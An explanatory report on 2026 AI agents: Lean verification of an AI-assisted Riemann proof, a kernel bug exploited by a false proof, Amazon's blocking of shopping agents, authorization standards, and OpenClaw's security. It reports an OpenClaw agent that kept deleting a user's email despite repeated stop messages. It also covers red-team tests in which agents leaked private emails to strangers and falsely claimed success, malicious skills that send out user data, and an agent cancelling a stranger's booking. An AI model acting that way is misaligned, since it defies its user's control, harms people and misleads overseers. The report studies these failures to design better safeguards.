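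4. The proof does not rely on a bug in the checker.

Computers did nearly all the work on the last three. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof. Volunteers also stated the hypothesis in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. People still had to read the statement to check that it matched the hypothesis.

### What people still had to examine

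The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state in Lean. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a mistake in that definition would change what the theorem means. The Lean and Mathlib communities write that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement. It was also already in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof.

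A formal statement of a theorem can look right and be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives an example in Lean that allows the numbers to be zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it has no valid proof and somebody would probably discover the error. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because an agent could prove the weaker statement and every computer check would pass.

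Buzzard found a related problem in the mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

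Some statements are too long to read carefully. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most unusual groups in it. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong definition would probably have made it impossible to prove.

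Alpöge's release also includes theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, and their statements are new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and shows that two of them depend on a strict inequality. If the inequality were not strict, genuine zeros on another line would make both statements false.

A proof's assumptions also need to be checked, because a Lean programmer can declare anything to be an axiom, including the theorem to be proved, and the kernel will accept it. Sutherland found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed this and scanned all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. He later confirmed a much shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, that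 proves the same five statements.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for mathematicians with the help of several AI models. At 265 pages, the guide still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove in ordinary mathematical language.

A Lean check also does not guarantee that a written explanation of the proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can change it until Lean accepts the result. They conclude that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The theorem Lean checked can still be true, but the written proof is a different argument from the one in Lean. Similarly, a user who reads an agent's summary of a report has not checked the report itself.

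### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can have faults of its own. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeating a simple calculation. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the code exploited a missing check in the kernel. The code also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's makers had already fixed in a newer version. The Lean team had a fix for the kernel an hour after someone reported the problem.

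Two independent checkers are much safer than one, but this case shows that a false proof can get past both. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still make con-leche fail, so the team also wrote a version in another programming language.

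Claude helped find the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that approved it. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, closely supervised Claude's work on con-leche and its correctness proof. The risk that a reviewer shares the blind spots of the model it checks is less of a concern here, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof and nanoda, developed by a different programmer, independently accepted the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

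### A travel plan

The Riemann proof had a short, exact specification that experts had agreed on before the agent started, but few errands have one. Bastounis and colleagues argue mathematically that no program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their result concerns the worst case, and many texts cause no trouble, but most everyday requests are far vaguer than a theorem.

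Suppose a user in New York asks an agent to "plan a long weekend in Lisbon for my mother's 70th birthday, for the three of us, under $2,800 and nothing too tiring". The agent returns a ten-page plan with these costs:

Flights: 3 × $520 = $1,560

Hotel: 2 rooms × 3 nights × $140 = $840

Airport transfers: $60

Birthday dinner: $240

Total: $2,700

The agent's addition is correct, but it left out the airline's charge of $40 per suitcase. The plan seems to leave $100 to spare, but three suitcases bring the cost of the trip to $2,820, which is $20 over budget. A program that only added up the agent's figures would approve the plan, while one that fetched the final price from the airline would catch the mistake.

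| Part of the plan | What software can check | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Final prices, with bags and taxes, against the $2,800 limit | Whether to give up a suitcase or spend $20 more |
| Timing | Gaps between flights, transfers and reservations, and conflicts in the travelers' calendars | Whether a 6 a.m. departure is worth the saving |
| Bookings | Names, dates and number of guests in the airline's and hotel's records | Who should share a room |
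| Sights | Opening hours on each museum's own website | Whether the mother would enjoy them |
| "Nothing too tiring" | Walking distances and stairs, once someone sets a limit | What tires this particular person |

The checks in the middle column are worth automating even though they don't cover everything. Suppose the plan contains 40 factual details, and each is independently right 99% of the time. The chance that all 40 are right is about 67% (0.99⁴⁰), so about one plan in three contains at least one error. If software catches and corrects nine errors in ten, each detail is right 99.9% of the time, and the chance that all 40 are right rises to about 96%. Few users would catch that many errors by reading ten pages, since people often miss errors even when asked to look for them.

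For the right-hand column, an agent could copy the division of labor in the Riemann proof. Before planning, it would write a short list of requirements for the user to correct: three travelers, $2,800 including bags, no departure before 9 a.m., no more than two miles of walking a day. Software would then check the long plan against the list, so the user would have to read perhaps ten lines carefully instead of ten pages.

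The list can be wrong in the same way as Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem, which looks complete but doesn't exclude zero. Suppose the mother cannot climb stairs. Her daughter has known this for years and doesn't think to mention it. The agent books a hotel with no elevator, and the booking passes every check. A missing requirement is harder to notice than an incorrect one, so the agent should also list its assumptions, such as that all three travelers can manage two flights of stairs. The daughter would probably notice that line. In case she doesn't, the agent could choose a room that she can cancel without charge.

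## Amazon's blocking of shopping agents and proof of authority

Delta Air Lines does not let AI agents book tickets. In the autumn of 2026, many companies began turning away agents that had a customer's permission. The biggest dispute was over shopping on Amazon.

### The block on Muse

On September 20, twelve days after Meta launched its Muse AI agent, Amazon blocked the agent from shopping on Amazon's site. A pop-up told users that access by an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to, according to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026). *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse entirely, but Meta declined.

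Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would use its store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse seemed to capture customers' credentials. The last complaint and Meta's assurance that Muse never sees a password can both be true, because Meta keeps the passwords on its own servers, hidden from Muse. Amazon therefore has reason to worry that another company holds its customers' credentials.

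Amazon also has money at stake. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its total revenue. An agent looking for the cheapest kettle can skip sponsored listings. In an earlier complaint quoted by RetailWire, Amazon said it had to build new systems to avoid billing advertisers for agents' visits. Amazon also has a competing assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which it added to its search bar in May.

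A spokesperson said that agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Muse would probably not have gained access just by operating openly, since Amazon had asked Meta to exclude the store altogether.

Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge, describes users' reports that Amazon had also blocked dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from the startup Instinct. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents from customers' accounts for security reasons, and Yelp allows only agents whose makers pay for its data. Meta has made agreements with Walmart, Best Buy and other retailers that let Muse shop on their sites.

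### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop the AI assistant in its Comet browser. The assistant can log in to a customer's account, compare products and place orders. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization.

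A district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the injunction before it took effect and overturned it on August 4.

The decision depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", and that the customer was the one accessing Amazon.

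At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung had raised a different analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. Perplexity compared its assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

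The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals. The court refused to reconsider on September 10, and the case is now back in the district court.

The decision is a limited victory for users. The court did not order Amazon to serve agents, so Amazon can still block them by technical means or regulate access through its terms of service. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, point out that contract and tort claims are still possible. If the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer may also be the one breaking its terms. Law professor Eric Goldman raises this issue in a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic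 AI Accessing Amazon*, and asks whether Amazon could now sue users.

The ruling may not protect Muse or dots either. Both browse from computers in their makers' clouds, not from the customer's device, although Meta's Muse does use the customer's account. Sheridan and colleagues, who advise retailers, think hacking claims are harder to sustain when an agent works through the customer's own account and device.

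### What a shop sees when an agent logs in

Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy running shoes in size 8 for no more than $100, and gives it her password for a shop. Once the shop's server receives the correct username and password, it treats every page request that follows as Ana's. Each request includes a line of text naming the browser, but any program can copy the line that Chrome sends.

The shop therefore cannot let the agent buy shoes while keeping it away from Ana's saved addresses. The shop's records do not show which orders she placed herself. To end the agent's access, she may have to change her password.

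A shop can use a visitor's speed or network address to guess whether it is software, but these guesses are sometimes wrong. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, describes ordinary anti-bot checks stopping agents even at Walmart, which had agreed to let Muse in.

A better system would let the agent prove both who it is and what Ana has authorized it to do. Surapani and colleagues explain that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may carry it out for a particular person.

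### Access that names the user and the agent

OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, already lets people give a program access without giving it their password. With an "on behalf of" version, Ana's purchase could work like this:

1. The agent sends Ana to the shop's own sign-in page, so only the shop receives her password.
2. The shop shows her what the agent has asked to do, and she approves it.
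3. The shop issues a token that names Ana as the customer and the agent as the one acting for her. In simplified form, it might contain:

```
customer:  Ana
acting:    Ana's shopping agent
allowed:   place one order, up to $100
expires:   Friday, 6 p.m.
```

4. The agent includes the token with each request. The shop checks its limits and records that the agent placed the order for Ana.
5. If Ana changes her mind, she cancels the token and keeps her password.

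The OAuth token exchange standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, calls this delegation and contrasts it with impersonation, in which the program is indistinguishable from the user. An agent using Ana's password impersonates her in this sense, even though she asked it to act for her.

Delegation depends on the shop, which has to build the sign-in page, offer a narrow enough permission and agree to issue the token. Amazon could solve most of its stated security problems this way, but it could also refuse a token to any agent it didn't want. A token that works for anyone who holds it is also still dangerous if it leaks, as PocketOS learned when its agent found one in a file.

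### Signed requests

An agent can identify itself without an account at the shop by digitally signing its requests. The agent's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing requires the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

RFC 9421, a standard from 2024, sets out how to sign a web request. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted in 2025, applies it to automated visitors:

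1. The operator publishes its public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software selects parts of the request, such as the site it is addressed to, adds the time and an expiry, and signs them.
3. The request carries the signature and the address where the shop can find the key.
4. The shop fetches the key and checks the signature. If someone has altered a signed part or the signature has expired, the check fails.

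OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. If Meta did the same for Muse, Amazon could no longer say that Muse failed to identify itself. But Amazon could also block Muse more easily, because it could tell which visitors were Muse. Companies with honest agents therefore have little reason to sign requests unless shops treat signed agents better.

The signature proves that the request came from software using, for example, Meta's key, but not that Ana asked for shoes or is a customer.

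### A purchase with a $100 limit

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 other organizations in September 2025. The protocol adds evidence of the user's instructions, mainly through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what someone has authorized. In the first published version, Ana's purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The agent restates her request in plain words: running shoes, size 8, no more than $100 in total, by Friday. Ana reads this on her phone and signs it. This is the intent mandate, and she can now put the phone away.
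2. The agent finds a pair for $84. Shipping is $6 and tax is $7.20, so the total is $97.20.
3. The shop signs a description of the order with that price, which commits it to the offer.
4. The shop compares the order with Ana's mandate. If it is unsure, it can insist that she come back and confirm.
5. A payment mandate goes to the card network and Ana's bank. It tells them that an agent was involved and whether Ana was present. The bank approves or declines the charge.

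If Ana stays to watch, she instead signs the finished order, which shows the exact shoes and price. That is stronger evidence of her consent, but she has to be available when the agent finds a pair.

| Party | What it can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Ana's key signed the mandate, and $97.20 is under her limit | What the agent is buying elsewhere |
| The bank | The charge is linked to a mandate for Ana's card | Whether these are the shoes she had in mind |
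| The agent's provider | The shop signed this offer at this price | Whether the shop will send what it described |
| Ana | What she authorized and what the shop promised | Whether the agent overlooked a better pair |

Suppose the shoes arrive and are too big. The agent bought a men's size 8, which in American sizing is about a size and a half larger than a women's 8. Every signature is valid, which proves where the messages came from, that nobody altered them and that Ana's key approved a purchase of this description, but not that the description captured what she wanted. If the agent had written "men's size 8" in its restatement, she might have noticed before signing, though a person who signs many mandates may come to read them as carelessly as people read permission prompts.

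An order's signatures can also all be valid when the agent has been deceived. If a fraudulent shop describes worthless shoes as excellent and charges $99, the order still matches the mandate.

The limit itself can fail when the agent uses more than one shop. Suppose it buys a pair for $60, decides that delivery will be too slow, and buys another for $60 elsewhere:

$60 + $60 = $120

Each shop sees a valid mandate and a price under $100. Only someone who sees both charges, such as the bank, can decline the second. PPC Land reports that Muse pays with a new card number for each transaction. This restricts what a thief can do with a stolen number, but it would enforce Ana's limit only if the bank counted the charges on both numbers toward the same $100. Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of several actions among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

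### Privacy and the power to recognize agents

A shop that checks Ana's limit also learns how much she is willing to pay. It could then raise the price of a $70 pair to $86, which would bring the total with shipping and tax to $99.36, just under her limit. Her bank could check the limit without telling the shop, but then the shop would have to trust the bank's answer. Mandates also record wishes that people do not normally give merchants in writing. If her identifier were the same at every shop, companies could combine her purchases into a profile, so a careful design would use different identifiers and show each party only the details it needs.

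The News International reports that since July, Amazon has left product names and pictures out of its confirmation emails so that competing AI systems cannot collect purchase data from them. Customers no longer see those details in the emails either.

Any scheme for recognizing agents also needs someone to decide which signatures to accept. A large retailer can demand payment or a partnership, and a large AI company can afford to agree. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no well-known key and no lawyer to negotiate with a retailer like Walmart. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports critics' concern that disclosure rules could become barriers to competition, especially since Amazon sells through its own assistant. Amazon compares shopping agents to delivery and travel services, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with. This comparison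 supports disclosure, but it does not show that a shop should be free to refuse every assistant except its own.

Open standards would reduce this power somewhat, because a small developer could build to the same rules as Meta. ClawBeat reports that Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on such a standard. Flanagan (2026) reports in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* that a working group on agents at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many of the web's standards, was still only a proposal in mid-November. She notes that agents increasingly rely on the same web page labels that help people with disabilities use those pages. Work on agents may improve accessibility or neglect it, and she thinks it is too early to tell which.

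### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Liability under payment law depends mainly on whether the customer authorized the charge, and lawmakers wrote that law with thieves and human helpers in mind. In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. But under Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, a charge is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Ana told her agent to buy shoes in size 8, and it did, so she would probably have to pay and hope the shop accepts returns.

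The answer is less clear if the agent ignores Ana's limit and spends $130. Regulation E covers debit cards, and its official commentary addresses a similar case. A consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable for that person's transactions, even those that exceed the authority given, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The commentary is about people, and whether it applies to software is unsettled. The Ninth Circuit's view of an agent as a tool might not help Ana either, because a purchase made with her tool looks like her own. But the court limited its holding to access under the hacking laws and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts.

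| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss in the United States |
|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong size within its instructions | Ana, unless the shop takes the shoes back |
| The shop sent something different from what it described | The shop, if Ana disputes the charge |
| A thief stole the card number and used it | The bank or the shop, apart from any small share the law leaves to Ana |
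| The agent exceeded a limit that Ana had set | Unsettled, and quite possibly Ana |
| A malicious web page tricked the agent into buying | Unsettled |

Signed mandates would help with the fourth case. Ana could show that she signed for $100 and that the shop accepted $130 when it could have refused the order. Without a mandate, she has only her chat with the agent, which the shop never saw. The shop needs evidence too. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to save detailed versions of their pages so they can distinguish what the page displayed from what an AI tool told the customer.

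Customers in the European Union and Britain have a simpler protection if the wrong size arrives. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for return shipping. The right applies whether the customer or the agent made the mistake. Exceptions include flights and hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

An agent's provider can also volunteer to pay. In October, after a user described sending Grok Bot a photograph of a credit card so that it could book a flight, Elon Musk promised that SpaceX would cover all losses if the agent bought the wrong thing or leaked card details, according to DoNews' *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026). A public promise is weaker than a term in the user's contract, and someone would still have to decide what counts as the wrong thing. But the cost need not be prohibitive. If one purchase in 100 went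 wrong and the average loss was $40, compensation would come to 40 cents a purchase:

$40 ÷ 100 = $0.40

A provider that paid this bill would have a reason to reduce the error rate.

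## OpenClaw: agents that no company operates

Meta and OpenAI can change every Muse or dot at once, because these agents run on the companies' own computers. OpenClaw has no such operator. It is a free, open-source program whose code anyone may read, copy and change, and users usually run it on a computer they control. Peter Steinberger, who created it, now works at OpenAI. Built In's *What Is OpenAI Getting From the OpenClaw Deal?* reports that the project has a foundation to preserve its independence.

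OpenClaw spread quickly in early 2026. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* reports that the project had 100,000 stars on GitHub in January and 250,000 by March. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. Running OpenClaw doesn't require an account, so there is no user count comparable to Meta's. At the end of January, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 21,000 installations that strangers could reach online, up from about 1,000 a week earlier. Many of these would still have required a token from visitors, and the scan could not detect installations behind home routers.

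### How OpenClaw works

The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that keeps running on the owner's machine. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), the owner writes to the agent through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and the gateway collects the chat history, the add-on skills and the list of permitted tools and sends them to a language model. The owner chooses the model. If the model belongs to a company such as Anthropic, that company receives whatever text the agent reads, even though the agent runs on the owner's machine.

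According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an OpenClaw agent keeps its character and memory in text files, including one for its personality called SOUL.md. The gateway adds the main files to the model's context at every turn. The agent can edit all the files, including its own operating instructions. The gateway also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and owners can schedule jobs for set times.

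By default, OpenClaw can reach all the files, credentials and services on the personal computer it runs on. Its sandbox was still off by default in August 2026, according to its documentation. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls such agents insecure by default because, in a single loop, they read text from strangers, act independently, use add-ons and have privileged access to the computer.

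### Skills from strangers

A skill is a folder that helps an agent do a new job. It contains a short description, instructions in ordinary language and often some programs. When a request matches the description, the agent reads the instructions and follows them. An attacker who writes a skill doesn't have to trick the agent into obeying a stranger's text, as in prompt injection, because the agent's owner has installed that text for it to follow.

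Some skills are malicious. A sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive describes one that looked normal but delivered a program that steals browser sessions, saved passwords and developers' keys from Macs. In early February, the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill store, and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%.

Other skills do a useful job but also tell the agent to do things the job doesn't require. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "deep-work", which records periods of concentrated work and graphs them. A user who asks for a report on the last seven days needs only the local records, but the skill also tells the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect network settings and the user's command history to send out.

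The researchers built a program, SkillScope, to find such extras. It maps a skill's instructions and code as a network of actions and flags those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. Then it generates tasks that a user might request and runs the skill with and without each flagged action. It counts an action as excessive if the user didn't authorize it or the task succeeds without it. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, SkillScope flagged actions in 8,328 and confirmed excessive ones in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total.

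The true number could be much lower than the 6,590 skills SkillScope flagged. On a test set of 200 skills that people had labeled, half of them excessive, SkillScope scored 94.53% on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Most skills in the marketplaces are harmless, so false alarms matter more there. If SkillScope wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills, more than 3,000 of the 6,590 would be false alarms.

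SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that the extra actions run only when a task requires them. In tests, this removed 88.56% of the excessive actions and left every legitimate task working. A skill store could run such a check before publishing a skill or update, which would protect owners who never read the code.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had told it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and to do nothing until she said so.

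Willison reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. A note in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on a list to keep, and another note described looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and ended the program.

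TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Both rely on Yue's account. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so she may have been able to recover some.

Yue attributes the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this step, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The model then had a request about clearing out an inbox and no sign that it needed permission.

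The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox probably never filled the model's memory, so the fault could not appear during the trial. Yue called her error a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

To guard against this kind of loss, OpenClaw's harness prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files shortly before compaction. This safeguard depends on the model recognizing what is important. Compaction would not have removed Yue's rule if she had written it in one of the files that the gateway supplies at every turn, though the model could still have disobeyed it. Since she only wanted suggestions, the surest protection would have been to give the agent access to read mail but not delete it.

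### Why her messages did not stop it

OpenClaw treats a few exact phrases as commands to stop. The harness acts on them itself instead of leaving the decision to the model. It passes any other message to the model as ordinary text.

Yue's phrases were probably not on the list. According to its release notes, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" in a test version numbered February 24, one day after the date of the incident record. That version also began to accept punctuation after a stop phrase. The notes don't mention Yue, but two of the new phrases match her messages word for word. By October, the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* also included "stop don't do anything".

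A May version of OpenClaw's *Queue steering* explains that an ordinary new message does not interrupt a tool call that is already running. The harness finishes the current batch of tool calls before showing the message to the model. If one of those calls is a command that loops through an entire inbox deleting emails, it may finish before the model reads "stop". OpenClaw may have handled messages somewhat differently in February.

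A longer list of stop phrases helps, but frightened people do not stick to a list. "Stop deleting my emails" is not among the English phrases in the October documentation, and according to the February notes, a stop phrase must stand alone. The harness would therefore pass the message to the model, which might not comply.

### What a dependable stop control needs

The stop control should not depend on the model to work. A button in the phone app would be better than a phrase, because a user might type the phrase without meaning it as a command. The button also needs its own connection to the harness so that a stop request never waits behind other messages.

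OpenClaw's agents can start background processes, which run separately and may continue after the model is stopped. According to the October documentation, users should ask the agent to end these processes, but this is a poor method if the agent has stopped following instructions. A complete stop would end the current tool call, all background processes and any sub-agents. It would also suspend the half-hourly checks and scheduled jobs, which could otherwise restart the agent.

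If the computer does not respond, the user needs a way to block the agent through the services it uses. Yue's mail service, for example, could let her cancel the agent's credential from her phone. The service would then reject further deletions even if the agent kept requesting them. This works only if the agent has its own credential and no copy of the user's password.

Stopping an agent suddenly can also cause problems. An agent changing a flight may have canceled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one. After a stop, the user therefore needs a list of finished and unfinished steps. The harness should take this list from its own log, because the agent's account may be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, several agents reported success at tasks they had not completed.

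Yue happened to be looking at her phone, but other owners may be asleep or at work, so the harness needs limits that stop the agent automatically. If the harness paused the agent after 20 deletions in an hour and waited for approval, the owner would lose at most 20 emails before the pause. An owner who wanted to delete 5,000 old messages could raise the limit for that job.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

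For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, and the agents could use email, Discord (a group messaging service) and their other tools without restriction. Several agents shared a Discord server, where they could talk to each other as well as to people.

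The participants found at least ten significant security breaches. One researcher asked someone else's agent, named Ash, to keep a password secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After more urging, it reset its whole email setup, which cut off its owner's access through the agent. Ash claimed the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website.

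Another participant invented an urgent problem and got Ash to list 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the participant. Ash then gave him the full text of nine. In a third test, an agent named Jarvis had a fictional owner whose email contained his Social Security number. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including bank and medical details.

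In these cases the agents did not reliably distinguish their owners from other people, and they tended to obey anyone whose request looked harmless. The same problem arises when two agents meet, since either could treat the other's message as a reason to act. In the study, agents passed unsafe practices to one another and spread a damaging accusation about a person.

Five of the sixteen cases describe failed attacks. For example, agents refused to fake an email's sender or resisted manipulation. In one case, agents coordinated about a suspicious request, so contact between agents can also spread caution.

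The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often. The researchers chose their own attacks and reported the most instructive ones, and a single success was enough to establish a weakness. The agents were also less independent than their design suggests. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, and the scheduled jobs often failed to start.

### Moltbook and a simulated market

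The day after the reset, Ash's owner asked it to summarize the previous day and post about it. Ash's long post on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, drew attention to the secret. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The accusation was false, since the person who owned the secret had approved the deletion, but the other agent had only public posts to go by.

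Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues, but that number is a poor guide to how many people were involved. In early February, the security company Wiz found an unprotected Moltbook database that listed about 1.5 million agents belonging to only 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The database also exposed the agents' tokens, which an outsider could have used to post as any agent. Readers therefore could not tell whether a striking post came from an agent, its owner or an intruder, so the site is weak evidence of how agents behave when left alone together.

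Microsoft researchers studied agents under more controlled conditions in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they released in November 2025. In the main experiments, 100 customer agents looked for meals or home repairs among 300 business agents. Each customer agent searched the listings, exchanged messages with businesses, compared their offers and paid for one. When the search returned only suitable businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for their customers, but they did much worse as the number of options grew.

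All the models also strongly favored the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A single customer might hardly notice this, because the first offer is often acceptable. But if most customers used such agents, businesses would learn to answer instantly and would have less reason to improve their prices or food. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may favor the first offer less.

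### Shared flaws and simultaneous failure

Testing one agent thoroughly does not show how a million of them will behave together. Suppose each of a million agents has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. The failures may be independent, or they may come from a shared flaw that makes all the agents fail together on one day in a million.

| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
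|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| A typical day | 0, 1 or 2 failures | No failures |
| Chance of more than 10 failures in a day | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| What happens on such a day | Usually 11 failures | 1,000,000 failures |

Each agent has the same record in both columns, so no amount of testing on a single agent could distinguish the two columns. The consequences are very different, because a mail service can help one customer restore an inbox in a day but cannot do the same for a million customers in that time.

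OpenClaw agents have a lot in common. Many use the same few models. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a paper on ideas that spread from agent to agent, tests agents with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md because most autonomous agents probably run something similar. Agents from other makers can share OpenClaw's flaws, since *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes that companies frequently base their agents on OpenClaw or copy its code. Many agents can also share a popular skill. If 5% of a million owners have installed it, one malicious update could reach 50,000 computers.

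If owners used a variety of models, a flaw in any one of them would do less damage. With owners spread evenly over four unrelated models, a flaw in one would affect a quarter of the agents. Using different models would not help against a fault in the harness, which all the agents run.

### Harm between obedient agents

Agents can also do harm together even when none is flawed and each does what its user wants. Willison describes a case from August 2026 in which an OpenClaw agent canceled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list, which moved its own user up. If every member had such an agent, the agents could keep canceling other members' places, and the list would become useless to everyone.

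An agent need not touch anyone else's booking to cause such a problem. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent to find a table for Saturday, and each agent reserves three so that its user can choose later:

1,000 users × 3 reservations = 3,000 tables booked

3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 tables canceled late or left empty

A reviewer model that checked any one of these agents would find nothing wrong, because booking a table is harmless and the user benefits from the choice. The problem appears only when many agents' bookings are added together. A restaurant could notice it and charge for late cancellations, while an operator such as Meta could notice it across thousands of restaurants and limit each agent to one reservation.

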